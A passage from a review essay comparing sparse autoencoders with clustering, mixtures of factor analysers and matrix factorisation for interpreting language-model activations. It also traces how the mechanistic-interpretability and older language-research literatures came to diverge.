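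Several components often covered the same topic. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 components with their three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. They think this is because a complex concept such as emotion occupies a group of neighbouring regions. Wang and colleagues' clusters had split vehicle parts in a similar way, but that looked like a side effect of clustering. The 61% result is consistent with either explanation.

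The reconstruction errors on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia show what the extra directions add. Lower is better, and errors are comparable only within a row:

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 8,000 | MFA, 8,000 | MFA, 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.265 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 6.622 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
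| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

Across all settings, the error of k-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times that of an MFA with the same number of components. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had the lowest error everywhere, but in their figures both MFA and k-means had lower error than the SAE at layer 8 of Llama, and the largest MFA narrowly beat the SAE at layer 18 of Gemma. A few tokens may explain the odd result for Llama, because squared error weights extreme vectors heavily and Llama's extreme vectors occur mostly at the first token.

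The SAE did better in the other two rows, although the largest MFA stores 352,000 vectors. Each MFA component learns its own directions, so a distinction that matters in many regions, such as capital versus lowercase letters, needs a separate direction in each one, whereas an SAE can use one latent for it everywhere. An MFA also does badly on vectors unlike its training data, because it has to assign them to some component even if none fits.

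### 0.96 against 0.29

Shafran and colleagues' most striking result concerns interpretability. They split 50 vectors per method into parts. For an MFA the parts are the centre and the offset from it, and for an SAE they are the active latents, each multiplied by its atom. They then judged which parts were interpretable and computed

$$\text{interpretability fraction} = \frac{\text{summed lengths of the interpretable parts}}{\text{summed lengths of all parts}}.$$

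The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs. About 75% of the active latents were not interpretable from the context.

However, the two methods were tested differently. For a latent, a language model read an existing description from Neuronpedia, a public website about SAE latents, and decided whether it was relevant to the token, so a good latent with a poor description would fail. For an MFA's offset, graduate students compared the vector's ten nearest neighbours within the component with the ten farthest vectors. They counted the offset as interpretable if the neighbours shared a concept that the distant group lacked or showed only weakly. This test doesn't depend on a written description, but it is also easier to pass, because texts with nearby vectors usually have something in common, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out for BERT.

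The formula favours the MFA because a centre is an absolute position, so it includes whatever all the layer's vectors have in common and can be very long. If a centre has length 10 and the offset length 3, an interpretable centre with an uninterpretable offset still scores 10/13, or 0.77. An SAE stores much of this shared part in a constant vector, which the formula leaves out.

Some latents that failed may also have a function unrelated to the topic of the text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma-2-2B that were active on more than 10% of tokens. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others helped control how certain the model's predictions were. When the researchers removed the subspace of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, almost no such latents appeared, so the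 signals come from the model rather than from SAE training.

The figures are good evidence that an MFA gives a shorter description, with two parts that people can usually interpret. Nobody applied the same test to MFA parts and SAE latents, so the figures don't show that the MFA parts are three times as interpretable.

### Finding and changing a single variable

Another test, from the MIB benchmark, measures whether a method can find the part of a vector that represents one variable. Researchers change that part and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. In one task, the variable is the continent, country or language associated with a place. In the other, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

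Shafran and colleagues used masking to select the useful parts of an MFA, the same technique that the benchmark applies to SAEs. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Model and variable | Principal components | SAE | MFA | Masking alone | Supervised directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
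| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAE in every row of the table. The supervised method learns directions for the task from labelled examples. The MFA beat it on continents and came close to it on languages and countries in Llama. Principal components did better than the MFA on answer position in Llama.

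For this table, Shafran and colleagues trained new MFAs on the benchmark's own training data instead of using the large ones fitted to general text. They used 25 or 50 components for the places task and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice task, and reported the best combination of settings. The SAE scores came from the benchmark's published results for large dictionaries. Some of the MFA's lead may therefore come from fitting the task's data. It would have been fairer to train an SAE on the same few texts, or to compare the large SAEs with one of the 32,000-component MFAs.

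When the researchers let the mask choose only among Gemma's centres, accuracy on places stayed the same (86%, 64% and 59% for continent, language and country), but accuracy on answer position fell from 80% to 39%. Knowing which cluster a vector belongs to was enough to find a place's continent but not an answer's position. The model represents that position as variation within a region, which plain k-means would discard.

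The other experiment replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser for all vectors. This analyser matched the MFA on the places task, so clustering can't explain the MFA's lead there. On the answer-position task it scored only 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that complex tasks need local directions. But principal components, which are also one set of directions for all inputs, scored 77.9% and 74.3%. The single analyser may have had too few directions, since it had only 25 or 50, the same number as one MFA component.

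### Steering

To steer a model is to change its activations so that its output moves towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues moved each vector part of the way towards a component's centre,

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k,$$

whereas with SAEs they added a multiple of a latent's atom. The models continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text fitted the concept and how fluent it was. The final score combined the two ratings at the best of 15 strengths, for 250 randomly chosen centres or latents per layer.

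On Gemma, the median score for the MFA centres was about twice that for the SAEs. On Llama it was about a third higher overall, except at layer 8. The text produced with the MFA centres was slightly less fluent than the SAEs' text but fitted the concepts much better. Adding more components did not consistently improve the results.

The steering method mattered as much as the choice of concept. In a preliminary test on Gemma, the centres averaged 0.24 when the researchers moved vectors towards them, but only 0.12 when they added the centres to the vectors. The SAE atoms averaged 0.18 with the first method and 0.20 with addition. If the researchers had used only addition, the usual method, the SAE would have scored higher than the centres. Moving a vector towards a centre also erases part of the original vector, which may be why this method suits centres, since they lie where real vectors occur.

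Putting the concept in the prompt steered towards known concepts better than either the MFA or the SAE did. So did ReFT-r1, which learns a direction for each concept from labelled examples. However, neither prompting nor ReFT-r1 can find concepts that nobody has named.

Matrix factorisation also did well at steering. In 2025, Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (semi-NMF) to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Activations in these layers can be negative, which rules out ordinary NMF. Semi-NMF allows negative values in the patterns and only requires the amount of each pattern in an activation to be non-negative. Each pattern combines a few units that tend to be active together, so a reader can see which units make up a feature. In an SAE, the sparsity is instead in the amounts, so only a few patterns are used for each activation. In their tests,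 the semi-NMF patterns steered the models better than SAE latents did, and better than the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

### SAE latents against the original units

Comparisons with clusters and factors do not show how much an SAE improves on the units it replaces. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using texts with known categories such as news topics, emotions and parts of speech. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the model's running vector. Earlier work had found such coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

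They first took the 80 most active units for each category and counted how many appeared on every list. For parts of speech, the lists overlapped by about 38% for Gemma's coordinates, 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and even less for an SAE with 65,000.

A unit can be active for two categories and still distinguish them, if its activation is around 2 for one and around 8 for the other. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the whole distribution of activations. For k categories with distributions f₁, …, f_k and average distribution M, a unit's separability is

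$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the unit behaves identically in every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Over five datasets, Gemma's coordinates averaged between 0.31 and 0.41, and the latents of the 65,000-latent SAE between 0.45 and 0.71.

Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to one category, which inflates the SAE's score. A latent that fires on only two texts in the dataset, both about sport, gets a perfect score even if it represents something unrelated that happened to occur in both. The rule raises the scores of rarely active latents far more than those of coordinates that are active on every token, and larger dictionaries have more such latents.

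Their tests of concept removal don't depend on that rule. The aim was to make the model fail on one category while leaving the others intact. The new method they proposed computes the probability that an activation x came from the target category c,

$$\pi_c(x) = \frac{f_c(x)}{\sum_m f_m(x)},$$

and multiplies the activation by 1 − π_c(x). This is the responsibility from a mixture model with equal weights, applied to one unit at a time. If an activation of 5 is three times as likely for sport as for the other topics put together, π is 0.75 and the activation shrinks to 1.25.

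This method removed concepts more selectively from SAE latents than from Gemma's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. For news topics, editing coordinates reduced accuracy on the target topic by 35 percentage points more than on the other topics. The difference was 60 points when editing the latents of one 65,000-latent SAE. The method also did the least harm to the model's ability to predict text.

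The SAE's advantage depended on the editing method. Setting the most active units to zero worked better on latents in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Haider and colleagues' range method from the previous year was much more selective on latents for news topics, but less selective for parts of speech. An SAE separates categories better than the model's coordinates do, but some overlap remains, and an editing method has to account for it.

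### How stable is a dictionary?

If an SAE's latents are the features a model uses, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find them again. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only 30% of latents recurred on Llama-3-8B. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments, about 46% to 66% of a standard dictionary's latents had a close match in another run, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their dictionary vectors.

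The latents that seemed most important were the least likely to recur in another run. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50.

The dominant direction also causes this. Suppose it is (1, 0, 0). One SAE may build it from the atoms (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), whose second coordinates cancel. Another may use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87). Both reconstructions are perfect, yet no atom in one SAE has a cosine above 0.25 with any atom in the other. If a researcher removes the first atom, nothing cancels the second atom's −0.87, and the model's predictions get worse. This makes the removed atom look important, although it represents nothing on its own.

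The problem is worst in SAEs that limit the number of active latents without penalising their size. A size penalty favours a single atom along (1, 0, 0), because building that direction from two slanted atoms takes larger weights in total. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred from 6% to 95% and barely changed reconstruction error. In the older type of SAE that Bricken and colleagues used, which has the penalty built in, 95% to 100% of the top-50 latents recurred in every model. Subtracting the dominant direction before training also helped, but neither change made whole dictionaries fully reproducible. With the direction removed, 44% to 68% of all latents recurred.

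Clusterings also depend on their starting points. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways to initialise an MFA, and the average distance between the final centres ranged from 72 to 144. They didn't report how many components recurred across runs, so there is no basis for calling MFAs more stable than SAEs.

A fixed dictionary can also represent the same noun with different latents in different sentences. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a noun keeps its latents when adjectives are added. If latents represent separate properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel", and looked at the latents active on the noun. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents active for the bare noun switched off, and more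 did so as adjectives were added. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs had kept nearly all of the noun's latents.

Many of the missing latents had been active on the noun in earlier layers, so the model may have already used that information. SAEs designed to keep a general latent active beside a more specific one showed a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the argument that sparse coding beats clustering by reusing features across combinations. The dictionaries do reuse latents, but some of the latents for "shovel" are active only when the noun has no adjective.

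### Features that aren't fixed directions

Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents pointing in nearly opposite directions whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering along such a pair moved the model towards whichever subject the latent had matched in that passage. For the strongest pairs, a language model judged only 2% to 5% of the results unclear when comparing them with examples from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. No single label would fit these latents, and a list of top examples from many texts would make them look mixed.

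Other features are curved. Bolik and colleagues cite studies that found circular and helical structures in language models. The days of the week, for example, can lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. An SAE can give each day its own latent, but its dictionary doesn't show that the seven belong together or what order they come in. An MFA component can keep the days together by including the plane of the circle within its ten directions, but it gets the shape wrong because a Gaussian is densest at its centre, where no day lies. Several components around the circle would fit better, but a researcher would then have to notice that they form a ring.

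### Where sparse autoencoders stand in late 2026

By 2026 expectations of SAEs were lower than in 2024, but developers were still releasing new ones. In *Position*, an argument about how researchers should use SAEs, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the results that lowered expectations. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's own activations. In another large test, four simple methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts, and both prompting and fine-tuning beat them at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority.

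Peng and colleagues point out that someone already knew the concept in all these tasks. They argue that SAEs are useful when the concept is unknown, for example to find out what makes people click on a headline or which concepts a model uses to do addition. Simple classifiers and prompts can't list candidates for such questions, but clusters and mixtures can, so the argument doesn't favour SAEs over them.

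Google released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs, in 2025, and the Qwen-Scope team presented its SAEs in 2026 as development tools for language models. Delisle and Tan tested several collections in November 2026. In Gemma Scope 2, the SAEs left about twice as large a share of the variance unexplained outside the dominant direction as overall. In Qwen-Scope, the share was about 99 times as large, but the gap almost vanished when Delisle and Tan left out the most extreme activations, as the Qwen-Scope team had done in training.

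### What each method assumes, finds and misses

The older methods and SAEs differ most in how many features they allow a vector to contain and in whether they start from units, whole vectors or labels:

| Method | Assumes | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering one word's contexts | Each occurrence has one sense | Common senses, without a dictionary | The same sense in other words |
| K-means and von Mises-Fisher mixtures | Each vector belongs to one group | Object parts, topics and frequent combinations of features | The separate features in a combination, and their strengths |
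| Mixture of factor analysers | Each vector lies in one region with a few directions of variation | Topics or words, and how their use varies | Links between similar variation in different regions |
| Sorting one unit's inputs | The chosen inputs are typical of what excites the unit | Facets of the unit | Features spread thinly over many units |
| Network dissection and its variants | The labels cover what units detect | Units that match known concepts | Concepts that aren't on the list |
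| NMF and semi-NMF | Features add up, with no negative amounts | Groups of units that are active together | Features that outnumber the units, unless the fit also enforces sparsity |
| Sparse autoencoders | Each vector is a sum of a few fixed directions | Many features at once, including some that no single unit represents | The shape of curved features, and meanings that change with context |

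## Which lessons were lost between the two literatures

The two 2023 studies that established SAEs didn't compare them with clustering, perhaps because the researchers didn't know the older work well. In February 2023, before either study came out, an interpretability researcher had similarly argued that AI safety researchers in general had given an old problem new names and so cut themselves off from the people already working on it.

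### Entanglement, polysemanticity and superposition

Since at least 2012, machine-learning researchers had called a representation "entangled" if its units mix conceptually distinct properties of the data, and by 2022 there were enough attempts to disentangle such representations to fill a survey. Arora and colleagues used "polysemous" and "superposition" for word vectors in 2016. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert described mixed neurons in 2017, and Olah and colleagues named them "polysemantic" in 2020. By one critic's count, those last two papers mention entanglement once, without a citation. Someone who learned the subject from them might never search for "entanglement".

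Softmax linear units were another example. They rely on competition between the units of a layer, which is an old remedy for entanglement. Even AlexNet used a form of it in 2012, but the critic found little about such precedents in the paper that introduced softmax linear units. The critic had also often heard safety researchers advise newcomers to start a project rather than read widely.

The critic conceded that Olah's group seemed to know about entanglement and that Elhage and colleagues had discussed earlier work much more thoroughly in 2022. The critic's main concern was therefore that people who read these researchers' papers might not go on to read the earlier work.

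Some readers agreed, but others objected. One replied that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that this can help because each brings its own perspective. To show harm, this reader said, the critic would need to find a result presented as new that an earlier paper already contained. The reader doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points with similar experiments. The critic didn't name one, and answered that the real problem was confusion and redundant work. Another reader defended reframing because a new description can reveal consequences people had missed in what they already know. The critic accepted this in general but not for polysemanticity.

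A missing citation is weak evidence that researchers didn't know about earlier work. A reader suggested that the inventors of causal scrubbing, a way to test explanations of a network, had overlooked closely related research. One of the inventors replied that they knew that research well and thought it importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it in their post.

Bricken and colleagues later argued that superposition is a separate idea from entanglement, because research on disentanglement typically looks for as many factors as the representation has dimensions, whereas superposition means there are more factors than dimensions. In the layer with two units, cats and cars were only entangled, but adding trees as a third feature created superposition. The difference matters in practice because trying to disentangle units can backfire under superposition, as seems to have happened with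 softmax linear units. So the critic was right that "polysemantic" is close in meaning to "entangled", but "in superposition" means something different.

The newer literature at first passed over a useful design from the older one. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey described an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues mentioned it in their 2023 study as a method for disentanglement, but they used a sparsity penalty, which has to be tuned. Eight months later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted the 2013 design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) and used it to train a large SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4. The design let them set the sparsity directly and gave a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction. According to a table by Klindt and colleagues, Subramanian and colleagues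 had already applied this type of autoencoder to word vectors.

### Two communities studying language models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how the two literatures separated in research on language models. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for working out how a network computes its output from its weights and units. He wanted to distinguish this from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a classification and were then the main way to interpret image classifiers. The approach was new in computer vision, but in 2021 the same line of research turned to language models, whose internals other researchers had been studying since at least 2016. These researchers had run their own workshop since 2018, and a leading conference on language processing had given them a track in 2020.

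Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of the argument that understanding language models could reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many established researchers therefore didn't know that the new community existed. Beginners often learned from guides that covered language models only from 2021 or 2022 onward, which would leave out all the work on splitting word senses.

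By 2023, language researchers were publicly complaining that the newcomers kept reinventing their tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe count sparse coding among the older community's long-standing interests and list seven papers on it from 2018 to 2023. They also credit the newcomers with much of the field's growth and popularity.

The history is a plausible explanation, but Saphra and Wiegreffe both published in the older community, and most of the complaints they quote are social media posts, which are better evidence of irritation than of what anyone had read. The history also can't explain why methods from computer vision dropped out, because Olah's group came from that field and had factorised the layers of an image classifier in 2018.

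### Debts the SAE researchers acknowledged

The reference lists of the two 2023 studies differ a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite 28 works, including two by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who developed sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex, and one by Yun and colleagues, who learned a dictionary for BERT. They don't cite Arora and colleagues, network dissection, the literature on disentanglement or Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning about BERT. They say that only a few earlier works had learned sparse dictionaries from pretrained models. That is fair only if word vectors don't count as pretrained models.

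Bricken and colleagues describe their work as part of a longer tradition. They credit Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Zhang and their colleagues with finding sparse structure in word vectors, and Yun and colleagues with extending the approach to transformers. Olshausen, who co-wrote the paper with Yun, also commented on a draft of theirs. For research on disentanglement, they refer readers to a survey co-written by the February critic. Readers of this study could therefore still trace SAEs back through word vectors to neuroscience.

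The literature's evaluation methods changed more than its citations. Several of the word-vector studies used an intrusion test, in which people try to find the word that doesn't belong among the top words for one dimension. Klindt and colleagues report that Murphy and colleagues raised precision on such a test from 46% to 92% in 2012 by making the vectors sparse and non-negative. In Faruqui and colleagues' version, accuracy rose from 57% to 71%, and the raters agreed with each other more often.

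The 2023 studies replaced such panels. Cunningham and colleagues used language models as judges because this scales to thousands of latents. Bricken and colleagues combined automated scores with blind ratings by a member of their own team. Klindt and colleagues call Bricken and colleagues' evidence "qualitative", which is too harsh, since both the ratings and the automated predictions produced scores. But neither 2023 study gave people from outside the project a task with a right answer, a choice made for scale that left them without an independent check.

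### Scoring against outside labels

Wang and colleagues had scored clusters against parts that people had marked on vehicles. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for four latents, replacing human labels with a formula. For a string s and a type of text such as DNA sequences, they computed

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{DNA})}{P(s)},$$

which is high if the string is much more likely in DNA than in text generally. Take eight letters made up of two tokens, each of which accounts for one token in 100,000. Ordinary text would produce the pair with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. Random DNA has four equally likely letters, so it would produce the string with probability (1/4)⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio is about 150,000, and the string counts as DNA.

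The DNA latent's activity had a correlation of 0.80 with this score, compared with 0.74 for Arabic script, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The researchers attributed the low base64 figure mostly to the formula, which also accepts hexadecimal strings, even though a separate latent responded to those. Network dissection had the same difficulty whenever its list of concepts didn't match what a unit detected.

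The researchers also checked how often the context was present when the latent was active (specificity) and how often the latent was active when the context was present (sensitivity). Agrawal and colleagues had called for both checks on supposed cat detectors in 2014. The Arabic latent missed the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent was active, and a list of top examples would not have revealed this.

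But these were four latents out of 4,096, chosen because their contexts are easy to define. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), who studied Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, explained that the technique doesn't extend to more abstract features. They asked another Claude model to rate, from 0 to 3, how well a latent's description fitted the text that activated it. These ratings measure only specificity, so a latent that responded to one in ten mentions of a bridge could get a perfect rating. Sensitivity is no longer among the claims they set out to establish for their example latents.

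The researchers used outside labels where they could and explained why they stopped. A month later, Gao and colleagues revived the idea with a measure of whether an SAE recovers features that researchers had hypothesised in advance. By 2026, Fereidouni and colleagues were testing SAEs on texts with known topics and emotions.

### Weak activations and random networks

SAE researchers did learn to look below the top activations, apparently from their own experience. Bricken and colleagues write that their earlier work had relied too heavily on top examples. For the new study, they divided each latent's activation range into 11 equal intervals and rated examples from 412 intervals in total. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones, which they saw as a possible sign that some latents point slightly away from the true feature.

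Cunningham and colleagues went less far, basing their explanations on top examples alone. The scores fell significantly when they tested these explanations only on random text, though the latents still scored higher than the alternatives, especially in early layers. Random text is a harsh test for a rare feature because a small sample may not contain it.

Language researchers had learned a related lesson from probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones, so a high score meant little without a random baseline.

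Bricken and colleagues included such a baseline, a model with shuffled weights. They report in an appendix that when Claude predicted activations from its own explanations, the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of the shuffled model's latents respond to a single token, which makes them easy to explain. Among the remaining latents, the real model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's did about as well as ordinary neurons. Human ratings also favoured the real model. The 2025 finding that SAEs get similar quality scores on random and trained transformers therefore had a precedent in one of the founding studies, though few people would have found it in an appendix.

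### A second dataset

The early SAE studies only partly followed Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to check every interpretation on several datasets. Cunningham and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and interpreted the latents on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. This shows the latents can be interpreted on text from a different source. But both the explanations and the scores came from OpenWebText, so an explanation that held only for web pages would still have scored well.

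Bricken and colleagues say that an interpretation should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including artificial examples. They drew their examples from the Pile, which is diverse, but pooling sources can hide a label's dependence on the data, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' figures suggest. Bricken and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second model trained on the same text, which tests whether a latent depends on the random initialization but not whether its label depends on the data.

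Templeton and colleagues ran a much harder test almost by accident. They trained their SAEs only on text, yet the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure also responded to relevant pictures. A label that came from a quirk of one text collection would be unlikely to carry over to photographs. But they had selected these four latents for their simple interpretations, so the result doesn't replace a routine check. Of the lessons examined here, this is the strongest candidate for one that was lost, because the founding studies neither adopted the check nor explained why it was unnecessary.

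### The number of latents

SAE researchers handled the choice of dictionary size better than most earlier researchers had handled the number of clusters. Bricken and colleagues published the latents of 90 dictionaries and followed individual features as they split in larger ones. They concluded that there may be no "correct" number, and that the number may matter less than it seems because a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of what a large one shows in detail. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparsity traded off smoothly against accuracy, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point, and took this as some evidence against a single right decomposition.

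Templeton and colleagues reported how many latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The shares imply the number that remained:

| Latents trained | Dead | Remaining, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

A dictionary 32 times as large therefore had only about 11 times as many working latents, so comparing nominal sizes would overestimate the gain almost threefold.

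### Clusters and regions

The missing comparison with clustering is harder to classify. Bricken and colleagues knew about clustering, because they grouped their method's latents on a map using HDBSCAN, the algorithm that Black and colleagues had applied to activations. But they didn't test clustering as an alternative to their method. Neither they nor Cunningham and colleagues explained why they left out the comparison, so it is unclear whether they thought it irrelevant. Others made the comparison only from 2025 on.

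For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues also tried a different alternative, subtracting the model's activations on a negative example from those on a positive one and using the difference as a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the examples that activated them most strongly, and most failed to steer the model as expected, even where a latent succeeded. They warned that these results applied only to directions built from very few examples. Later tests with more labelled data favoured the simple methods.

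The idea that a feature might be a region instead of a direction has a clearer history. Cunningham and colleagues knew about polytopes through Sharkey, though their paper doesn't cite that work. Bricken and colleagues reached a similar idea from their own results. The small networks of 2022 had led them to expect latents to spread out evenly, but related latents pointed in similar directions. They suggested that some features might be "manifolds", continuous shapes with more than one dimension. No finite list of directions would describe such a shape uniquely, which could explain why latents kept splitting as dictionaries grew.

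Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a complaint, posted in 2024, about watching the newer community rediscover manifolds in real time. "Rediscover" is a fair word, but the SAE researchers had already considered alternatives to directions. They worked on directions first because they had a method for finding those in very large models. Templeton and colleagues still defined features as directions in 2024, two years before Shafran and colleagues fitted their mixture of regions to Llama and Gemma.
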